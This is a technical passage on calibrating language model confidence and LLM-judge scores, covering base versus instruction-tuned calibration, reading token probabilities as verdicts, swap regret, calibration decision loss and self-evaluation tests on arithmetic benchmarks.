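Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal for a family of changes if no change in the family lowers its average loss on D. In the relevant family, each change reweights the replies in the top class by a factor that depends only on the confidence. They prove that, for every model, collapsing function B and distribution D, the model is calibrated with respect to B on D exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for this family. They also prove that a model close to having one property is close to having the other.

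The equivalence doesn't show that real models have either property. For that, the argument needs two more steps, and neither has a full proof.

One step is to assume that a trained base model has no easily learned improvements left. This is weaker than assuming that the model is as good as it could be. Błasiok and colleagues partly justified the assumption in earlier work by proving a version for networks slightly larger than needed to represent the improvements. Strictly, the assumption also requires the model to have trained on the test distribution, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training text is broad enough for models to behave as if they had. They add that a model can be calibrated on several test sets at once, a form of multicalibration, if it can easily identify which set a question comes from.

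The other step is to show that the reweighting is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely it has to start adjusting at the first token. Let g be the probability that the reply ends up in the top class once a given token has been added, and let c be the factor applied to replies in that class. The new probability of the token is proportional to

old probability × (1 + (c − 1)g).

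In the Paris example, lowering the class's probability from 0.70 to 0.60 requires c = 0.643. At the first position, g is 1 for "Paris" and "It's", 0.625 for "The" and 0 for "Rome". The rule multiplies the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's" by 0.643, "The" by 0.777 and "Rome" by 1, then rescales all four to sum to one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this if it is given the values of g. They don't prove that training would find such a circuit.

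The complete argument is therefore a conjecture with one proved step. The conjecture is that a base model will be calibrated on a distribution if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own replies will divide between the classes. Testing this condition doesn't require the correct answers, because it concerns only the model's own replies.

Three predictions follow. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Instruction-tuned models may not be, because much of their further training to follow instructions and please users doesn't minimize cross-entropy. Models should also lose calibration when they reason first, because they can't predict their final answer to a hard problem before working it out.

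### The tests across models and answer styles

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests of these predictions. The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models). The prompts contained five worked examples and asked for a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer. Another language model grouped the replies by meaning where matching their text wasn't enough.

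| Model | Direct answer, short or full sentence | Reasoning first, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The strongest evidence comes from base models. They were calibrated on full sentences as well as single words, despite variation in phrasing. They were also calibrated on SimpleQA, even though its questions were selected to be hard for other models, which tends to make a model look overconfident. Among base models that answered directly, more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

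The failures were large. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of about 0.03 or less when it answered directly and 0.20 when it reasoned first. For the instruction-tuned version, the error in one of the direct styles was 0.95. An error that large is possible only if a model is almost certain of its answers and almost all of them are wrong. (The error measure is a smoothed version of the ECE.)

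Base models that reason are underconfident because the definition sets confidence to the share of replies that give the most common answer. Suppose 30 of the 50 replies to a problem give the right answer and the other 20 give a variety of wrong ones. The confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is right. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% and the model is heavily underconfident. Agreement between samples can therefore identify the right answer while understating the probability that it is right.

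Instruction-tuned models differ from their base versions in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference worsened their calibration. A narrower comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second was the base model trained further on example replies, still minimizing cross-entropy. The third was the second version after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour replies that people or other models preferred. The third version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

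The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism directly. They trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own final answers from the question alone, separately for each answer style. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on succeeded and poorly calibrated where it failed, which was mostly when the model reasoned first. This supports the conjecture, but the test covered only fifteen combinations of model and answer style, all on GSM8K. Other explanations remain possible, because problems that need a lot of reasoning differ from easy ones in more than how predictable their answers are.

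Later work has tried to train models to be calibrated, which an ordinary reward for correct answers doesn't aim to do. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) combines that reward with one that makes agreement in meaning between sampled answers track correctness.

### Reading a judge's "yes" and "no"

A common way to score an answer is to ask a judge whether it is correct and rescale the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one. Several tokens can express the same verdict, so *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) first adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, and does the same for no.

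Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.04, "No" 0.05 and "no" 0.01. The remaining 0.40 is on tokens such as "The" and "Well", which begin longer replies. The score is 0.54/0.60 = 0.90.

Rescaling 0.54 to 0.54/0.60 = 0.90 assumes that the longer replies would divide between yes and no in the same proportions as the short ones. If half of the longer replies, which have a total probability of 0.40, end in approval, the probability that the judge will approve the answer is 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. Reporting the total probability on the permitted tokens, here 0.60, shows how much the rescaled value depends on this assumption.

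Interfaces that return only the most probable tokens cause another problem. *MoVa* (2025), which uses language models to label moral values in text, rescales the probabilities of the tokens "0" and "1" in the same way. If the opposite label is missing from the top 20 tokens, the chosen label gets a score of exactly 1. This usually changes the score very little, because the missing probability is tiny. But a score of 1 has infinite log-odds, so Platt scaling can't use it without an adjustment. One wrong answer with that score also makes the average log loss infinite.

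The results of Nakkiran and colleagues give little reason to trust such a score. In their notation, B sorts the judge's replies into approvals and rejections, and y is the reference verdict. A base model that gives its verdict immediately might be calibrated on familiar kinds of questions. But judges are usually instruction-tuned, and many reason before giving a verdict. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in either case.

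### Reading the digits 1 to 5

The same calculation works for ratings. Suppose a judge gives "3" a probability of 0.10, "4" 0.50 and "5" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 on tokens that are not ratings. Rescaling the three ratings to sum to 1 gives 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25. The last two add up to 0.875, which is at best the probability that this judge would print a 4 or a 5. Some users read it as the probability that the answer deserves at least a 4, but only people's ratings can show whether people would give the answer a 4 or a 5.

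Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, show how much token probabilities can differ from the probability that an answer is right. They treat grouping answers by meaning as one case of a more general method, in which a function turns free text into whatever the task needs. For a judge, it turns "Very harmful, so five" into the number 5. They sampled 20 replies per prompt from four models. In one task, the models rated how correct an answer was from 0 to 4. The researchers used human ratings to learn a map from the model's distribution over ratings to a better calibrated one, then output the rating with the smallest expected absolute error. For Gemma-3-12B, the average distance from the human rating fell from 0.90 to 0.79.

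After recalibration, the output was almost never 4, the top rating. The method outputs the rating with the smallest expected absolute error, which is the median, so it can output a 4 only if the probability of a 4 is at least one half. A judge's 4 therefore did not make a human 4 more likely than not. It could still be evidence that an answer was better than average, since the method usually turned it into a 3.

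### Label wording and the rest of the prompt

The choice of label words can change a score even when the answer being judged stays the same. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) documented this for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. On a test with equal numbers of articles on 14 topics, GPT-3 chose the label "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose labels more often if they were more common on the web. Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples in the prompt. When a small version of GPT-3 was given the same four labelled film reviews in different orders, its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%.

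Much of the error came from scores that were too high or too low overall. For one film-review prompt, the model gave "Positive" a high probability too often, so the usual threshold of 0.5 classified many negative reviews as positive. Raising the threshold to 0.68 gave an accuracy of 94%, because the scores already ranked the reviews in nearly the right order.

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, a correction that needs no labelled data. They replaced the review with content-free text, such as "N/A", and found that one prompt still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the content-free text. A review with 0.65 for "Positive" and 0.35 for "Negative" gets 0.65/0.618 = 1.05 and 0.35/0.382 = 0.92, so it stays positive. A review with 0.60 and 0.40 gets 0.97 and 1.05, so it becomes negative. In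 effect, the threshold for "Positive" moves from 0.5 to 0.618. The procedure raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

With two labels, contextual calibration subtracts a constant from the log-odds of every score, in this case 0.48, which is the same form as the correction for a new base rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that, despite its name, the method doesn't aim to make confidence match accuracy. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) note in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* that it implicitly assumes all classes are equally common, so a judge that sees mostly bad answers would still need the base-rate correction.

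The method also suits judges badly because "N/A", though neutral as a film review, is a wrong answer to a factual question. A judge should give it a low probability of being correct, and dividing by that probability would inflate the scores of all the other answers.

Estienne and colleagues found that uncorrected label probabilities can be worse than a constant forecast, which ignores the text and gives each class its overall frequency. They tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion on five classification tasks. Their main measure is the model's cross-entropy divided by that of the constant forecast, so a value above 1 means the model did worse. Llama was above 1 on four tasks and Qwen on three, with Qwen reaching 3.62 on a task that sorts banking queries into 77 classes.

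Both models still chose labels more accurately than the constant forecast. On encyclopedia articles, for instance, Qwen made 39% as many errors as always guessing one class would, but its cross-entropy was 2.22 times that of the constant forecast. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better, but the result shows that choosing labels well is no evidence that a model's probabilities are good.

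With labelled examples, adjusting the scores by a separate shift for each class and a common scaling factor improved the probabilities much more than temperature scaling alone. Estienne and colleagues infer that a large part of the error was a mismatch between the model's implied base rates and the true ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this mismatch, since with two classes, for example, it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

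### What would make the score a probability of correctness

Checking whether token probabilities match the probability that an answer is right requires a comparison with reference labels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) made this comparison for a judge that chose between two answers, A and B, in each of 490 pairs. The table shows the four bins with token probabilities below 0.8.

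| Mean token probability that A is better | Share of pairs in which A was better |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.69 | 0.36 |

In the lowest bin, the judge gave A almost no chance of being better, yet A was better in nearly a third of the pairs. The share of pairs in which A was better also falls over the last three bins, so no increasing curve can match it. Isotonic regression would merge those three bins into a single step. The average gap between the judge's probability and the observed share was 0.27 over all the bins, compared with 0.12 when the judge stated a probability in words.

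*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a more favourable case, a small classifier trained to check answers against a reference answer. The classifier's probabilities were already reasonably close to the observed accuracy in each bin, and a temperature of 1.75 made the match nearly perfect. At that temperature, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.78. The check against labels supports reading that 0.78 as the probability that an answer is correct, for answers like those in the check.

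Labelled answers for checking a judge should come from the setting where it will be used and go through exactly the same procedure, with the same model version, prompt, label words and rule for combining tokens. There must also be enough of them for the check to be informative. With 100 labelled answers in a bin and an observed share of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is about 0.08 either way. Comparing the judge's Brier score or cross-entropy with that of a constant forecast is also useful, because Estienne and colleagues found that label probabilities often fail to beat one. If the scores need recalibrating, the final check needs labels that were not used to fit the recalibration curve.

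The result holds only while the conditions stay the same. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the prompt and the kind of text don't change, and Gulati and Wunder call for a new validation whenever the model, the data or the way of running the judge changes. Even changing the labels from "yes" and "no" to "correct" and "incorrect" changes which token probabilities go into the score, so the judge has to be run again on the old labelled sample.

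## What each kind of decision needs from a score

Suppose a company uses a judge to decide which of a model's answers to release. Releasing a bad answer costs 9, withholding a good one costs 1, and a right decision costs nothing. If an answer is good with probability p, the expected cost is 9(1 − p) for releasing it and p for withholding it. Releasing is at least as cheap when

9(1 − p) ≤ p, which means p ≥ 0.9.

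In general, the threshold is the cost of a bad release divided by the sum of the two costs, so it depends only on their ratio. If the costs were equal, the threshold would be 0.5.

The rule requires the true probability that an answer is good, but the company has only a score. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.95 are good only 80% of the time. Releasing one costs 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 on average and withholding it costs 0.8, so trusting the score wastes 1.0 per answer. If the true share of good answers is q, the two costs differ by 9(1 − q) − q = 10(0.9 − q). Trusting the score is therefore wasteful only when the score and the true share are on opposite sides of the 0.9 threshold, and the average waste per answer is then ten times the distance between the true share and the threshold.

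### Swap regret

Swap regret measures this kind of waste for any decision. It is the most that the average result of many past decisions could have improved through replacements of every instance of one action with another, such as withholding every answer that was released. If the company released only the answers that scored 0.95, its swap regret on them is 1.0 per answer.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that goes back to Foster and Vohra in the 1990s. By that theorem, predictions are calibrated exactly when everyone who takes them at face value has no swap regret, whatever the decision.

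If the scores are calibrated, no swap can help. For every score v, a share v of the answers with that score is good, so the action that is best for a probability of v is also best for that group.

For the other direction, Gopalan and Hu use a single task in which any miscalibration causes regret. The user reports a number a and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. A user who trusts the score reports its value, v. If the share of good answers at that score is q, reporting q instead would have raised the average payoff there by (v − q)². The regret is therefore zero only if v = q at every score. For the twenty arithmetic answers in the table near the start, the regret is 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.03, the same amount by which recalibration lowered the Brier score.

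The theorem covers all decisions together, and swap regret for a single decision can be zero even when the scores are wrong. Suppose half the released answers score 0.95 and are all good, while the other half score 0.92 and are good 80% of the time. Overall 90% are good, so releasing all of them gives the same loss as withholding all of them, and the swap regret is zero. Yet withholding only those at 0.92 would have reduced the loss by 1.0 on each. Swapping by action can't separate the two groups because both were released.

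Calibration's second benefit is that users can predict their average cost, which Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call "no surprises" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. If a company releases answers with a calibrated score of 0.95, its average cost will be the expected 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 per answer. Neither benefit implies low costs. If 60% of answers are correct and a judge scores every answer 0.6, the score is calibrated, but the best rule based on it is to withhold everything, at an average cost of 0.6 per answer.

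### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn the theorem into a measure of error called the calibration decision loss (CDL). For a given task, they consider how much a trusting user's average payoff would rise if each score were replaced by the true share of good answers among answers with that score. The CDL is the largest such rise over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. This range only sets the unit, since doubling every payoff doubles the loss.

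The CDL is at most twice the ECE. For a task with two actions, this follows from the same reasoning as the release rule. With payoffs between 0 and 1, each of the two possible mistakes reduces the payoff by at most 1, so the two reductions sum to at most 2. If the threshold is t, the waste per answer is at most 2|q − t|. Waste occurs only when t lies between the score v and the true share q, and |q − t| is then at most |q − v|. Averaging over all answers gives at most twice the ECE. The bound also covers tasks with more actions, such as one that adds "send to a person", because their waste is no greater than that of the worst two-action task whose reductions sum to 2.

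A simple case reaches the bound. Suppose every answer scores 0.5 and 55% are good, so the ECE is 0.05. A user who considers both kinds of error equally bad and withholds answers that score exactly 0.5 is right 45% of the time. Showing every answer would be right 55% of the time, so the loss is 0.10.

Often the loss is much smaller. In Hu and Wu's example, half the forecasts are 0.4, with a true share of 0.2, and half are 0.6, with a true share of 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 0.5 as its true share. A user with a threshold of 0.7 loses by rejecting the items forecast at 0.6, since their true share is 0.8.

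Gopalan and Hu give an example in which the loss is small for every user. Scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, and each is 0.1 too high, so the ECE is 0.1. For any threshold, only scores between the threshold and 0.1 above it lead to a wrong decision. These are about a ninth of all scores, and their true shares are on average 0.05 below the threshold, so the loss is at most 2 × 0.05/9, or about 0.011. An ECE of 0.1 can therefore mean a loss from about 0.01 to 0.2, depending on where the errors are.

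### What a sample can't guarantee

Bairaktari and colleagues show that no calibration measure computed from a sample of labeled answers can give every user who takes scores at face value a useful upper limit on their losses from doing so. They set two requirements for such a measure. On any collection of scores and outcomes, it must be at least as large as the swap regret of every trusting user with payoffs between 0 and 1. On samples from a perfectly calibrated source, it must shrink to zero as the sample grows.

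Their counterexample has scores spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and each outcome is 1 with a probability equal to its score and 0 otherwise. The source is perfectly calibrated, but no two scores in a sample are equal, so each score comes with only one outcome. A user who reports a number a and receives 1 − (a − y)² could, with hindsight, replace each score v with the outcome y that followed. That gains (v − y)² per item, which is at least (1/3)² = 1/9. The measure must therefore be at least 1/9 on every sample, so it can't shrink to zero even with more data, because each new item brings a new score.

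The second requirement concerns the measure computed directly on the sample. For the squared version of the ECE, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) rules out a better estimator. If a predictor's scores can take every value in some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator and any sample size there are cases in which the estimator's average result differs from the true value by about 0.125 or more.

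To see why, compare two cases. In the first, each outcome is randomly 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 equals the score, so there is no calibration error. In the second, each score always has the same outcome, but the zeros and ones are so irregularly arranged along the scale that they look random. The calibration error is large in this case, yet samples without repeated scores look the same as in the first.

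The result holds only when scores almost never repeat, as with raw token probabilities. A judge that gives only whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 has five possible scores, so a large enough sample will show the true share at each.

### Rounding before acting

One way around the impossibility is to round fine-grained scores so that they repeat. Bairaktari and colleagues let the user round each score before treating it as a probability. In the simplest version, the user rounds down to a grid with steps of 1/m, and twice the ECE of the rounded scores bounds the loss of every user who rounds the same way. The measurement has an error of roughly 1/m from rounding and √(m/T) from chance, where T is the number of labels. With 1,000 labels and steps of 0.1, both errors are about 0.1. Halving both requires steps of 0.05 and 8,000 labels.

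Rounding down can fail, as an example in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) shows. A forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated, but a user who takes an umbrella at 50% or above is wrong every day. Rounding down to a multiple of 10% gives forecasts of 50% and 40%, and the user is still wrong every day. Hartline and colleagues instead add random noise to the forecasts, so that rainy and dry days can get the same forecast.

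Bairaktari and colleagues get a similar effect by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged. With steps of 10 percentage points, 49.99% becomes 50% with probability 0.999. The user then treats nearly all days alike and is right about half the time. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), uses this rounding with a step size about equal to the calibration error. A user who rounds this way has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL. The estimation error falls roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many labels, instead of eight times as many. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure of this kind improves on that rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

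The guarantee is loose when one mistake is much worse than the other. In a simulation with 1,000 labels and a well-fitted predictor, the SCDL averaged 0.016, which limits the regret to 0.064 when the worst mistake has a loss of 1. The company's worst mistake has a loss of 9, so its limit is about 0.58 per answer. By comparison, withholding every answer would lose at most 1 per answer.

Rounding also discards information, and the regret doesn't account for this. Suppose equal numbers of answers score 0.91 and 0.98, and 85% of the first set and 97% of the second are good. Rounding both scores down to 0.9 puts the answers in one group that is 91% good. Releasing the whole group then has no regret, although withholding the answers that scored 0.91 would have reduced the expected loss by 0.5 for each.

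### Restricting the swaps

The other approach is to let users take scores at face value but compare those scores with fewer possible replacements. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, allow only monotone swaps, which replace scores without reversing the order of any two. They argue that a rule such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50% is an unrealistic standard because nobody would follow it.

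The cutoff calibration error is based on a sum for each range of scores, which adds up outcome minus score for the items in that range. The error is the largest absolute sum over all ranges, divided by the total number of items. In the table of twenty answers, the ten at 0.9 contribute −2, the five at 0.6 contribute 0 and the five at 0.2 contribute +1. The largest absolute sum is therefore 2, and the cutoff error is 2/20 = 0.10, compared with an ECE of 0.15. A trusting user whose two costs sum to 1 loses at most twice the cutoff error compared with the best monotone swap. The error in estimating the cutoff error falls as 1/√T.

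Gopalan and colleagues worked out which other sets of swaps can be checked with a sample. Monotone swaps can, and so can swaps that cross any given level only a limited number of times. Swaps that are only required to change slowly with the score can't, because a slowly changing function can still cross a threshold many times, and each crossing reverses a decision.

Recalibrating the table of twenty answers is a monotone swap, and it corrects overconfidence. Bairaktari and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that monotone swaps catch only scores that are too high or too low overall, and miss over- and underconfidence. Monotone swaps can't, however, correct for a true share that falls as the score rises. In a simulation with a deliberately reversed predictor, the cutoff error no longer tracked the swap regret, but the SCDL tracked it moderately well and the ordinary binned ECE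 tracked it closely.

Such reversals are a practical concern for judges. In the earlier test on 490 pairs, over part of the scale, answer A was better less often as the judge's probability for A rose. Restricting the swaps is reasonable when the true share is known to rise with the judge's score. Rounding is safer for an unchecked judge because it requires no assumption about the shape of the errors.

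### A fixed threshold

These measures protect every possible user, but most users of a judge have one decision in mind. The company with a threshold of 0.9 needs the level to be right only near 0.9, so that the score and the true share fall on the same side of the threshold. It doesn't matter whether a score of 0.3 should be 0.1. If the true share rises with the score, it passes 0.9 at one point on the judge's scale, and the company can use that point as its threshold. Small errors in locating that point do little harm, since releasing answers that are good 88% of the time loses an average of only 0.2 per answer.

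A low overall ECE does not make this check unnecessary. Suppose 5% of answers score 0.95 but only 55% of them are good, while all other scores are below 0.9 and perfectly calibrated. The ECE is only 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. But the overconfident answers are the only ones the company releases, at an average cost of 4.05 each, when withholding them would have cost 0.55. Labels are most useful near the threshold, and if the company's costs or base rate change, it needs to check a different part of the scale.

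### Picking the best of several answers

Someone who picks the highest-scoring of sixteen answers to a question needs scores that rank those sixteen correctly. The scores' absolute values don't matter, and neither do comparisons between answers to different questions.

The usual measures can therefore look good for a judge that is useless for picking the best answer to a question. Suppose half the answers are to easy questions and half are to hard ones, and 90% of the answers to easy questions are good but only 30% of the answers to hard ones are. A judge that scores every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.3 is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.81, because most good answers are to easy questions and most bad ones are to hard questions. But it gives the same score to every answer to a given question, so picking by score is no better than picking at random.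 Testing a judge for this use requires comparing its scores for answers to the same question.

If the user releases the picked answer only when it is good enough, the score's level matters as well. Picking also changes the mix of answers, so a score calibrated on all answers may not be calibrated on the picked ones.

### Reporting a pass rate

A pass rate can be right even when many verdicts are wrong, as long as the errors cancel. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are good, and a judge accepts 60 bad ones and rejects 60 good ones. It still accepts 600, so the reported pass rate is the correct 60%, although 12% of its verdicts are wrong. If the errors don't cancel but the net error is known, the user can subtract it from the reported rate.

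By contrast, the scores that are all 0.1 too high change few decisions based on a threshold, because few of them are close to it. But their average overstates the pass rate by 10 percentage points.

Counting the answers that score above a threshold can give the wrong pass rate even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. If a judge gives every answer 0.6 and 60% are good, a threshold of 0.5 gives a pass rate of 100% and a threshold of 0.9 gives 0%. The average score gives the correct 60%. A threshold chosen by weighing the harm of accepting a bad answer against the harm of rejecting a good one is generally the wrong one for counting.

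### Comparing two systems

Write r for a system's true pass rate and b for the judge's error in estimating it. The estimated difference between systems A and B is

(r_A + b_A) − (r_B + b_B) = (r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B).

When a judge compares two systems, its errors cancel if they are equal, however large. Suppose the true rates are 60% for A and 65% for B. If the judge adds 8 points to both, it reports 68% and 73%, and the difference is correct. If it adds 8 points to A and 2 to B, it reports 68% and 67% and ranks the worse system first.

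A judge that treats both systems alike can still make different errors in their scores. Suppose that for both systems it accepts 90% of the good answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of the bad ones (its specificity). If 60% of A's answers and 65% of B's are good, the judge accepts 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 62% of A's answers and 65.5% of B's. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3.5. In general, when sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.7. The order is therefore preserved whenever the judge does better than chance, but the gap shrinks unless the judge is perfect.

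### Why ordering leaves the level open

People often test a judge by checking whether it prefers the better of two answers to the same task. A judge that gets a perfect result on this test could still report any pass rate.

Let s_ij be the score of answer j to task i. For each task, choose any positive number a_i and any number b_i, and define new scores

s′_ij = a_i s_ij + b_i.

For two answers j and k to the same task, s′_ij − s′_ik = a_i(s_ij − s_ik). Since a_i is positive, the difference keeps its sign, so the new scores rank the answers to each task in the same order as the old ones and lead to the same picks.

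Now fix a threshold t between 0 and 1, and suppose the n answers to a task have different scores. Choose a cut-point m_i anywhere on the old scale and set b_i = t − a_i m_i. The new score becomes

s′_ij = t + a_i(s_ij − m_i),

which is above t exactly when the old score is above m_i. A small enough a_i keeps all the new scores between 0 and 1. Moving m_i from above the highest old score to below the lowest changes the number of accepted answers from 0 to n, one at a time. The table shows this for four answers with old scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.9 and a_i = 0.1.

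| Cut-point m_i | New scores | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.87, 0.89 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.89, 0.91, 0.93 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 | 4 of 4 |

The cut-point can differ between tasks, so the same ordering within each task can occur with any pass rate from 0% to 100%. Using the same a and b for all tasks would also preserve the ordering between tasks, but the pass rate could still be 0% or 100%.

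Correcting the level of the scores requires labels on an absolute scale, such as "acceptable" or "7 out of 9". The number of labels needed depends on how much the distortion varies. In the example of the five case summaries, every score was four points too low, so a single human rating would have revealed the shift. If each task has its own stretch and shift, correcting the scores exactly requires at least two ratings per task, and labels from one task don't help with the next.

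## Tests on questions with known answers

When a question has a known answer, a tester can mark the model's reply right or wrong and compare the marks with the model's confidence. Testers can do this for thousands of questions without human ratings. They can also take a method from one question distribution to another and check which results still hold. Most of these tests examine a model's confidence in its own answers.

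### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. The model acts as a pointwise judge of its own work. They tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, story completion and programming.

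P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mainly corrected the level of the scores. But the examples came from the same test as the questions, and may have shown the model how often it answers such questions correctly.

Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers. Testing a judge on a weak model's answers may therefore overstate how well it will do on a strong model's.

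Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The model answered each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked "know" and 10 marked "don't know". The table shows the results for the largest model, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks listed.

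| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia predictor ranked arithmetic questions very well, but the overall level of its confidence scores was wrong, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the predictor also trained on arithmetic. On story completion, it gave low confidence scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

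Neither predictor had trained on word problems. The one with broader training did better on them, but it went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. A user can't correct the scores on an unfamiliar kind of question in advance without knowing whether they will be too high or too low.

### Comparing sources of confidence on arithmetic

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of confidence on the same answers. The study used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The questions came from three sets of school arithmetic problems: GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers.

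The answer-token score averages the probabilities of the tokens in the final number, and the whole-response score also includes the tokens in the reasoning. Self-verification is P(True). The dropout score comes from recomputing the answer tokens' probabilities several times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and treating disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. The table gives the ECE of each score for two of the models.

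| Model and test | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Whole response | Self-verification | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 93.8% | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 70.1% | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.188 |

For Qwen3-4B, the ECE of the answer-token score is almost exactly the model's error rate on both tests, because the score is close to 1 for nearly every answer. The low ECE of 0.062 on GSM8K therefore reflects only the model's high accuracy.

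The whole-response average had a lower ECE than the answer-token average for every model on every test. Ma and colleagues found that the average token probability tends to rise during a response that ends in a right answer and fall during one that ends in a wrong answer. The difference at any one token is too small to identify an error, but the differences add up over the whole response.

Llama's good result on GSM8K looks partly like a coincidence, though. If the whole-response score is too high throughout GSMHard, an ECE of 0.457 at 35% accuracy means an average confidence of about 0.81, close to the model's 82% accuracy on GSM8K. The typical token probability seems to have barely changed between the two tests, while accuracy fell by more than half.

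Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, but the comparison is uneven because Ma and colleagues used 100 labelled problems to choose the dropout rate for each model and test, which is in effect a form of recalibration. On those problems, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 for Llama-3.1-8B lowered the ECE from 0.31 to 0.14 on GSMHard but raised it from 0.16 to 0.58 on GSM8K.

A harder test is to compare each score with a constant forecast, which gives every answer a probability equal to the model's overall accuracy. On GSMHard, five models and six scores (the four in the table and two that use geometric means) make 30 combinations. The constant forecast had the better (lower) Brier score in 29 of them. The exception was dropout with Qwen3-8B, which had a Brier score of 0.148 against 0.154 for the constant forecast.

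Adding the true-or-false question for self-verification to the end of the original response, instead of starting a new prompt, cut the extra tokens to process by 88% on average. The ECE was as good or better in 10 of 15 cases, but for Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard it rose from 0.333 to 0.465.

### How many labels recalibration needs

Ma and colleagues recalibrated Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token score using isotonic regression on labelled problems from the same set. This reduced the ECE from 0.622 to 0.064 on GSMHard and from 0.166 to 0.056 on GSM8K. They had between 700 and 7,473 labelled problems per set, but about 50 were enough for a large improvement.

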